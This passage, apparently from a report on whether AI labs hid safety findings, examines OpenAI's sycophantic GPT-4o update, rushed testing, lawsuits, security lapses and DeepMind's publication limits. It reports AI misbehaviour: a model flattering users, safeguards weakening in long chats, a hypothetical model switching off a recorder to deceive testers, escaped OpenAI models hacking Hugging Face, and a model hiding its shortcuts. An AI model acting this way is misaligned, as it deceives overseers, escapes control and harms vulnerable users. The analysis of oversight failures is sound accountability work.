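Users did not hear about the testers' doubts on the day of the release. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", and OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. But it is doubtful that OpenAI had a dangerous result to report, because it had expected the changes to be fairly subtle and the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off was barely more than a hunch. A week after the release, OpenAI volunteered both the testers' misgivings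 and its own decision to disregard them. If it had been set on hiding the warning, it would have blamed the automated tests and not mentioned the testers.

OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, heard that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

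The two accounts can both be literally true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, and OpenAI did admit that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But the post-mortem suggests that a few testers felt vaguely uneasy, while the employees describe a team that had identified and named the problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI misreported its process by making the warning sound vaguer than it was, and it had less excuse for overruling that warning.

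The late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. According to the Times, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced responses", which was true compared with the April update. Altman was blunter on X, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". He disclosed the fault, but not in a way likely to make a vulnerable person careful with the chatbot.

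This decision looks worse than the release on 25 April, because by then OpenAI's leaders had more evidence than their testers' unease. They had seen what a more extreme version did, and in March they had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman had asked a few lieutenants to look into the messages. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of distress, though it later did and published estimates of how many users were affected.

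In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

### Reports of even shorter tests

After the GPT-4o launch, Held told the Post that OpenAI was committed to allowing more time for testing in future. Nine months later, on 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models, down from months. Its eight sources also said that the tests had become less thorough, according to a summary by Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with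 six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless".

The comparison with GPT-4 may be a little unfair, since OpenAI spent part of those months making the model safer. Automated tests can also do in hours what once took people weeks, so shorter testing isn't always worse. But the sources also complained about thoroughness and resources, and eight people giving similar accounts are better evidence than one, even if all of them are anonymous.

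When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. That was not much of an answer, because a policy on what to test doesn't show how long testers had. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" inside OpenAI, adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Someone in that position can see colleagues rushing but may not know whether they have broken a commitment.

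OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering update, two weeks after the Financial Times story. This was a separate weakness from too little testing time. More days for the tests OpenAI did have would probably have produced more good scores, so the update does not prove that the story was right.

### What the lawsuits add about the 2024 launch

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he killed himself that April. They alleged that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers, Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues (2025), wrote that Altman had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 but moved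 the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model the next day. They also wrote that when safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, Altman "personally overruled them".

If that last claim is true, the pressure the Post's sources described came from OpenAI's leadership, and Altman knew that his staff objected. But the lawyers named no source for the claim and attributed the one-week test to "reports". A complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove, so it is weaker evidence than testimony.

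Lawsuits have also added to the Post's story. The Post attributed its best-known quotation to one of three "people familiar with the matter". The Raines' complaint calls that person "an OpenAI employee" who "revealed" it, and the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says the employee "admitted" it. The Carrier complaint and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both allege that OpenAI compressed "months of safety testing" into a week, although the Post had not reported that anyone planned months of tests. The Lines complaint adds Ilya Sutskever's accusation that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", but Sutskever compiled his memo in 2023, before GPT-4o came out.

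Edelson and colleagues also claim that the rushed launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, starting with Sutskever's resignation the next day. But he had stopped working there the previous November, so the one week of tests in May was probably not why he left.

A bigger difficulty for the families is that the rushed tests covered weapons, hacking, political persuasion and autonomy. They did not simulate months of conversation with a suicidal teenager, and extending them until August would not have changed that. The Post's report supports the families' claim that OpenAI put its launch date first, but it doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did with Adam Raine.

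The Raines' lawyers have better evidence in OpenAI's publications. Five days before the launch, the company issued new rules for its models' behaviour. TIME quotes two of them, that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" when a user brings up self-harm and that it "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The lawyers consider these contradictory and blame the rush. A counsellor might easily follow both rules, but a chatbot that has to keep talking for hours has many more chances to break the second. Critics can't accuse OpenAI of hiding the rules, since it published them, though they can fault its judgement.

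The lawyers also compare GPT-4o's scores in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for its handling of requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

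The Raines' lawyers accuse OpenAI of having hidden this flaw. Of all the allegations about GPT-4o's testing, theirs comes closest to a suppressed finding, because OpenAI had observed dangerous behaviour and has admitted knowing about it. But it is unclear when OpenAI found out, and the lawyers themselves leave open whether it discovered the flaw during the 2024 tests or "in the ensuing months". If its leaders knew in May 2024 and kept quiet for 15 months, they suppressed a finding. The problem was a weak process if OpenAI first measured the flaw while preparing GPT-5's tests in the summer of 2025, since it had spent a year testing its chatbot one question at a time while people were talking to it for hours. Dated test records would show when OpenAI found the flaw, and a court can order the company to hand them over.

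More plaintiffs now have a reason to ask for such records. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and had failed to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The states filed separately, but they share the same lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the complaints should not count as eight independent investigations. To prove that OpenAI failed to disclose "known" risks, the states will need evidence of what it knew and when, which the Raines' lawyers did not have when they amended their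 complaint.

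## Security gaps, an undisclosed break-in and William Saunders's Senate testimony

Former OpenAI staff also accused the company of failing to protect its models from theft. On 17 September 2024, Saunders, testifying alongside Helen Toner, told a Senate subcommittee that for "long periods of time" he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) shows that he testified under oath, although nobody questioned him on OpenAI's behalf.

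### What stolen weights would mean

A model such as GPT-4 consists mainly of its weights, the huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Training takes months and a great many chips. But the finished weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without repeating the training.

OpenAI's customers use GPT-4 through the company's servers, so OpenAI can block requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. It can do none of this to a thief who has the weights, and the thief can train the model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests. OpenAI also can't recover stolen weights. David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta, made the same point at the same hearing about weights that a company deliberately publishes: "you never get them back".

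How much harm a theft would do depends on the model. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. If that was right, a theft of GPT-4 a year earlier would mostly have hurt OpenAI's business and helped its rivals. Saunders was more worried about later models that could help novices make biological weapons. He told the senators that OpenAI would have to get its security right before building them, or someone might steal a system before the company had worked out what it could do.

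The risk of theft also depends on how many people could have taken the weights, because a foreign intelligence service needs only one who can be bribed or threatened, or who is careless with a password. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of helping a thief, willingly or not. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 1% with ten people and about 26% with 300. The worry about insiders is reasonable. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm, as Fortune (2024) noted.

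Saunders described a weak security process and did not say that anyone had stolen a model. The security gaps did not depend on how the models behaved. He blamed a company goal called "maintaining research velocity", which made OpenAI reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers.

Saunders was in a good position to know what he could have opened himself. But he gave no dates, did not describe the vulnerabilities, and did not say whether managers knew about them or how long they took to fix. He had good reasons to be vague, since details could have helped an attacker and might have breached his confidentiality agreement. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the claim in public. Saunders also contrasted the gaps with OpenAI's public claims to take security seriously, but those claims are too general to count as misreporting a process.

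### The warning about biological weapons

In his sworn testimony, Saunders attributed a dangerous ability to a particular model only once, when he said that OpenAI's new system, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI (2024) had already reported this in the o1 system card, dated 12 September, five days before the hearing.

| | Saunders | OpenAI's system card |
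|---|---|---|
| The ability | "helping experts in planning to reproduce a known biological threat" | "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" |
| How serious it is | The first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk | Medium risk, the highest level at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release |
| Help for experts | No limit mentioned | A limited risk, because these experts already know a great deal |
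| Help for non-experts | Not mentioned | Not enough to create a threat, because they lack laboratory skills that the model cannot replace |

The wording is so close to the card's that Saunders was almost certainly drawing on it, and he had left OpenAI seven months earlier. His remark that o1 was the first such system also follows from published ratings, since OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's biological risk as low in August. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group knew about the worrying result and the company published it, so the finding was not suppressed.

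Saunders left out the card's reassurances, which made the result sound somewhat worse. He used it to support his complaint about rushed testing and did not accuse OpenAI of hiding it. He also credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests. He told the senators that the company often sets a release date and promises it to customers before deciding how much safety work to do.

The card gives him some support. METR, the outside evaluation group, received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and had to finish by 9 September. It could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities. OpenAI ran its own hacking tests on a near-final version of o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of the high-school tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI noticed and published the difference, and still judged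 the risk to be low. But a company that tests only a near-final model could miss such an improvement.

OpenAI's reassurance about non-experts soon became outdated as its models improved. In July 2025 the company announced that it was treating ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks, as having high biological and chemical capability. OpenAI again issued the warning itself, saying the model might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

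### The break-in of 2023

Early in 2023, while Saunders worked at OpenAI, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technologies. The hacker learned something about how OpenAI designed its AI but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

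OpenAI's executives disclosed the break-in to employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and to the board, but not to the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the newspaper's two anonymous sources, the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was acting alone and had no known ties to a foreign state.

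The first reason is fairly good, because companies warn customers about a theft mainly so that the customers can protect themselves, and these customers had lost nothing. The second is weaker, because a private individual can sell what he steals, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out whether he was working for anyone. If the executives had misjudged him, their silence would have left the government unaware of a foreign theft.

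The break-in almost certainly happened. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had "addressed" the incident and told the board about it. The executives therefore kept the board better informed about the break-in than about some other events from the same period. Directors complained that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter and of Microsoft's test in India by chance.

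In October 2024, OpenAI announced that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent its staff emails with malicious attachments, and that the company's security controls had stopped the emails from reaching employees' corporate accounts. OpenAI may have become more open about attacks since 2023, but a failed attack is also much easier to announce than a successful one.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

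Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, argued in a 2023 memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. He described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He first showed the memo to colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later there was "a major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The directors apparently pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, the leaders were unhappy with him, and HR gave him an official warning. He says someone in HR told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

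OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner agrees that OpenAI accused him of a leak but says the accusation was unfounded. He had written down ideas for future safety and security measures and shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback, which he says was normal at the company. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. The company had already made a similar date public in July 2023, when it gave itself four years to solve superalignment. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation, because he had not at first remembered whom he had sent the document to.

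He says, though, that OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, "because of the security memo." Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation." She also said OpenAI disagreed with his descriptions of its security.

These accounts conflict, and neither is sworn. OpenAI may mean that the leak caused the dismissal and the memo only made the penalty harsher, but that reading doesn't fit easily with Bourgeois's denial. Izmailov's dismissal slightly supports OpenAI's account, because he also lost his job over an alleged leak and nobody has reported that he wrote a security memo. But Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal a lawyer asked him about his team's loyalty to the company and what he had been doing when the board dismissed Altman. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever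 and one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. OpenAI could have had a political motive largely unrelated to the leak or the memo.

He also turned down equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign the exit agreement. That suggests he sincerely wanted to be free to speak, but he could still have misremembered a tense meeting. The written warning and any record of the dismissal meeting would be much better evidence, but neither is public.

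It is also unclear which incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times wrote that he had alluded to the 2023 break-in on the podcast, and that he sent his memo to the board after it. But Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the break-in and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Aschenbrenner joined around July 2023, as the superalignment team was getting started, and he places the "major security incident" a few weeks after he wrote the memo. If Bourgeois and Aschenbrenner are both right, Aschenbrenner was talking about a second incident that OpenAI has never described publicly. According to a correction to the interview transcript, a previously linked item was not the incident he meant, but the correction doesn't identify the right one. He may also have learned about the earlier break-in late or mixed up the order of events, so a second incident is possible but unproven.

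If OpenAI punished Aschenbrenner for writing to its directors, its oversight had a serious weakness. Writing to the board leaks nothing to outsiders, and punishing someone for it would give other employees good reason to keep bad news from the board. But the memo was about security and access, and he has not said that it contained a dangerous test result.

### Why a hidden break-in is a different kind of secret

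OpenAI's leaders deliberately concealed the 2023 break-in from the public for about 15 months after telling staff. But they hid a human hacker's actions and the weakness of the company's defences, so the case fails the second part of the test for a suppressed finding.

Suppose a hacker reads the staff messages at Tarn, the invented company, and Tarn tells nobody outside. Its customers would wrongly think its security was sound. But if Tarn had published the 14 runs in which its model switched off the recorder, hiding the break-in would not change what customers knew about the model. Learning about the break-in would give them reason to worry about theft, but no new reason to think the model deceives its testers.

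OpenAI's executives said they kept the break-in from the public because no customer had lost data and no foreign government was involved. This showed that they would withhold bad news when they saw no duty to share it, which is some reason to suspect the company would hide other embarrassments. But their reasons would not justify hiding a model's ability to help build a weapon, and OpenAI published signs of that ability when it found them in o1.

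The two kinds of secret can overlap if the intruder is an AI model. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* how OpenAI's escaped models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The hack was both a security failure and dangerous behaviour by a model.

OpenAI disclosed the incident the same month, so it did not suppress the main finding. But members of Congress complained, in a letter posted by Rep. Casar's office, that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August and pointed to its technical presentation at the Black Hat security conference. In a letter his office published on 2 September 2026, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and said it revealed improper sandboxing, meaning that OpenAI had not properly isolated the models' test environment. OpenAI could have a legitimate reason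 to withhold parts of the logs, because they might show other attackers how to break in. But the logs should also show what the models did, so they could contain a suppressed finding, whereas the 2023 break-in left no comparable record of a model's actions.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to review the company's practices over 90 days. Its members included five of OpenAI's technical and policy leaders, among them Matt Knight, the head of security. OpenAI said it would also consult former government cybersecurity officials. On 16 September, the day before Saunders testified, the company announced the results of the review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee would become an independent arm of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and could delay a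 model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Another member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

OpenAI also said it was working to divide up internal information more strictly and hire more security staff for round-the-clock monitoring. It did not admit to the gaps Saunders described, but stricter divisions would make sense if hundreds of its employees could reach its most valuable files.

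By July 2025, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. It had started this work in 2024 and sped it up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that employees could now see only the projects they had clearance for, a practice known as "tenting", and that internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that entry to sensitive labs required fingerprint scans.

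These measures should make it much harder for an ordinary engineer to steal a model's weights. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The measures would do less to prevent that, because anyone with a customer account can collect answers.

Tenting also has a drawback for safety. While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees with clearance could discuss the project with the people working on it. Such restrictions reduce the number of people who could steal a model, but also the number who could learn about a worrying test result and report it if managers did nothing. Saunders and Aschenbrenner could criticise OpenAI's security partly because they had seen much of the company from inside.

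After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In August 2026 it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also promised more computing power for research into how its systems reason and act. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the incident.

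The models had also got into OpenAI's research infrastructure, despite the 2025 overhaul. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that the models combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that had leaked online. Unknown flaws are hard for any company to defend against, but leaked credentials are a much more ordinary lapse.

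## Research publication and model reports at Google DeepMind

Former Google DeepMind staff made far fewer public allegations in 2024 and 2025 than former OpenAI staff. Most were about research papers, which DeepMind's scientists said had become much harder to publish. Journalists, campaigners and British lawmakers also criticized Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before the safety report. They could see that the report was missing without inside knowledge.

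### What the two signatories said

Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda were the only people from DeepMind among the 13 who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kumar, a former research engineer there, had studied problems such as reward tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the process that scores its behaviour. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, describes his research and later software work but includes no complaint by him about DeepMind. He doesn't appear to have made one elsewhere.

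Nanda leads a DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that he had signed the letter, but not because of "anything I want to warn about at my current or former employers", and that he had no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed partly to make clear that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI, because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to prove that it deserved the public's trust.

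Nanda still worked at DeepMind, so he had a reason to be polite. But he could have signed without mentioning his employer, and he chose to say that he had nothing to report. Still, he was only one researcher and couldn't vouch for the whole company.

### Stricter rules for publishing papers

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Under the new rules, researchers needed several approvals to publish, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the wait applied to "strategic" papers, particularly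 those about generative AI.

The fullest summary of the scientists' claims, ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, describes different treatment for different kinds of paper.

| Subject of the paper | What DeepMind allegedly did | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's inner workings, or research useful to rivals | Delayed the paper for up to six months or refused to publish it | To keep rivals from copying the work |
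| A comparison in which Gemini did worse than a rival | Refused to publish it | To protect Gemini's reputation |
| A weakness in a rival's model | Refused to publish it in some cases | To avoid seeming hostile |

Google had an obvious commercial reason for the first of these policies. In 2017 its researchers published the design of the Transformer, the type of neural network OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing that paper today. A former researcher said the company now cared more about products and less about research "for the general public good".

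DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. It also said it was balancing its commitment to AI research against strategic and competitive interests. In saying so, it came close to conceding the scientists' account of its motive, but it didn't address the claim that it had held back papers because they made Gemini look bad.

Summaries of the Financial Times report differ on how strict DeepMind was about such papers. According to one, three former scientists described the company as "reluctant" to release them. According to ITdaily, DeepMind did not allow their release at all. The difference matters for working out what the public never saw, because a reluctant company might still release a paper after months of argument.

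### Could the rules have hidden a dangerous result?

None of the accounts names a specific dangerous result. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* describes the unflattering papers as showing "weaker performance" by Google's models. If that means Gemini solved fewer maths problems than GPT-4, DeepMind hid a result that was embarrassing but harmless, and that result fails the second part of the test for a suppressed finding.

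A rule against publishing results that make Gemini look worse than a rival could block both harmless findings and ones that reveal a danger. For example, one paper might show that Gemini is worse than GPT-4 at maths, and another that it is easier to trick into helping with a cyberattack. A reviewer protecting the product would have a reason to stop both. Stopping the second would suppress a safety finding, and a purely commercial motive would not excuse that. Such cases would be less likely, though, because most comparisons between models are about ordinary performance, so those are the papers reviewers would mostly stop.

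The papers about rivals' weaknesses are more worrying, because a weakness in any widely used chatbot may well be dangerous. DeepMind's apparent motive is also odd, since a company that cared only about beating OpenAI would presumably have been happy to publish. The most important question is whether DeepMind told the rival privately. If it did, the rival could fix the flaw, and keeping the details out of the press might even have been safer. If DeepMind told nobody and the flaw was serious, it suppressed a finding about someone else's model. The published summaries don't identify the flaws or show whether DeepMind reported them.

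Four weeks before the Financial Times story, Nicholas Carlini, a DeepMind researcher who studies how to attack AI models, described the approval process under his own name as he left Google after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He said that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules said.

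Carlini's account is better evidence than anonymous quotations, and it extends the problem to security research, where a blocked paper is more likely to contain something the public needs to know. He was moving to Anthropic, a competitor, but he praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He also admitted that he was giving up a fantastic job over something he found "mildly annoying", which isn't how people usually describe a cover-up.

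Carlini also kept the details of his complaints private because he saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing them. He thinks security flaws should be public by default, so he would be unlikely to say that about a dangerous result his employer had hidden. He may not have known about every blocked paper, but his account suggests a slow and overcautious review process rather than a suppressed finding.

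### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins" on standard tests. Anyone could use it for free from the first day, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google published no information about safety testing with the release.

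Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. TIME reported that the card was eight pages long and had only a brief section on safety tests. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" in Fortune. Google left out the details of specific tests until 28 April, 34 days after the release, when it added a 17-page document. It reported there that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though not to a dangerous level. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers could not tell whether they included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

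On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Nolan (2025) reported the letter the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who warned of a dangerous race if companies treated such commitments as optional. They asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports.

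At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether and how outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

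The passages that the critics quote set no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept both promises, only late. That argument is weak given the purpose of the promises, because people want a safety report when they are deciding whether to use or worry about a model, and by late April a great many were already using this one. Still, without a deadline, it is harder to prove that Google broke its commitment than that it published its report late. The lawmakers had a stronger case about the outside testers, because Google had agreed to explain how outsiders were involved, and mentioning unnamed testers does very little to explain that.

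### Google's defence

Google first defended the missing model card by calling the release "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google used such limited releases to collect feedback and improve the model. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card about them when it launched the finished version.

This policy would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions, saying on X that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". The lawmakers objected that Google couldn't escape its obligations by labelling a public model experimental. They were right, since the label didn't reduce the number of people exposed to any fault.

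In August a spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks during development, including by the UK institute. The company also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it gave the model to the UK institute only after the public release. The spokesperson's statement was true if the experimental version still counted as being in development, but most readers would have assumed that the institute got the model before the public did. Google came close to misreporting its process, though it did disclose when the institute received the model.

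Whether Google also suppressed a finding depends partly on when it ran its tests. If Doshi was right that they were complete by early April, Google kept a notable result about hacking from the public for several weeks. But Google judged the ability not yet dangerous, and it held back the whole safety report under a general policy for experimental models, so it would have delayed reassuring results too. If the tests were unfinished when the model came out, the process was weak and Doshi's assurance was wrong. Either way, Google published the hacking result within five weeks, which suggests it was not trying to hide it.

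Other companies were also slow to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 87 days to publish its system card for GPT-4o and 22 days to publish one for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 by the time of the lawmakers' letter, more than a month after the model's release. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, said his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. The letter is therefore not a finding that Google behaved worse than its competitors.

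### Contracts that banned criticism for life

DeepMind's staff may have said little because they were afraid to speak. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that contracts banned some of DeepMind's British staff from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), employees began checking their contracts after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned that October over Google's military work and spoke to the BBC despite the ban.

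According to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, many DeepMind employees accepted their ban as a condition of being hired, whereas OpenAI had imposed its ban on people who were leaving. The DeepMind employees were therefore bound by it throughout their employment, including when they decided whether to sign an open letter. One employee said that even if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

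A Google executive told staff that the company did not apply the ban to former employees. Google has also dropped the lifelong part of the ban from new contracts, but employees want it removed from old ones too. Until that happens, former researchers who want to speak have to trust the executive's assurance, which contradicts the contracts they signed.

The ban makes the silence of DeepMind's former staff less reassuring, but those who spoke revealed no hidden test results. Liguori objected to military AI. According to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), so did Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned after Google signed a Pentagon contract and, in his view, failed to impose safeguards on it. Two more researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause enormous harm. In *'AI Has The Potential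 To Kill Us All'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Chughtai thought progress might be outpacing alignment research, a concern about the whole field.

Dex Hunter-Torricke, a communications executive who left DeepMind in late 2025, told TIME about his career promoting technology companies: "I only told half the story." The half he left out was about society. In City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings*, he predicts falling incomes for workers and extreme inequality by mid-century, but doesn't describe dangerous behaviour by any model.

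### How much of the case against OpenAI applies to Google

Much of the evidence against OpenAI concerns what Sam Altman told his directors and staff, and it can't be extended to Google. None of DeepMind's critics accused its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, of misleading a board about a safety review, or described the company skipping one, as Microsoft allegedly did in India.

The complaints about commercial pressure at OpenAI also apply to Google DeepMind. DeepMind scientists said that product interests determined which papers came out, and Google released its model to the public before publishing the safety report. Replacing Altman as OpenAI's chief executive would not remove that pressure, so the company's troubles probably don't come only from his character.

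Outsiders also know much less about Google. A lawsuit and a boardroom fight made OpenAI's internal messages and sworn testimony public, while the claims about DeepMind's blocked papers still depend mostly on anonymous scientists. Google has since voluntarily disclosed some unflattering results, including a 2026 training error that made a model less open about its shortcuts, so its reviewers evidently don't block all such findings. Google has published neither the papers they allegedly blocked before April 2025 nor the reviewers' comments, which would show whether any of the papers reported a danger.

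## Economic research and user data that OpenAI was accused of holding back

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to release research showing that AI could harm jobs and the economy, and that this had led one of its economists, Tom Cunningham, to leave. In October 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had challenged the company to show that it had made ChatGPT safer for people in mental distress. Both complaints concern evidence that OpenAI had, or could have collected, but did not publish.

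### Cunningham's parting message

Cunningham worked on OpenAI's economic research team, which studies how people use ChatGPT and how AI affects work. Wired reported that he left in September 2025 because he had concluded that publishing good research there had become difficult. In a parting message to colleagues, he said the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

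Wired reported that the economists were under pressure. Gizmodo's retelling went further, saying that in Cunningham's view the team was already pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Wired's account is closer to the source, though it relied on people who knew of the message, and Cunningham declined to comment.

Four anonymous people told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Gizmodo's example of such findings is data on the jobs that AI might replace. Neither outlet names a paper, a dataset or a number, and nobody has publicly identified an unpublished result. Managers may have blocked finished studies or discouraged economists from starting such research.

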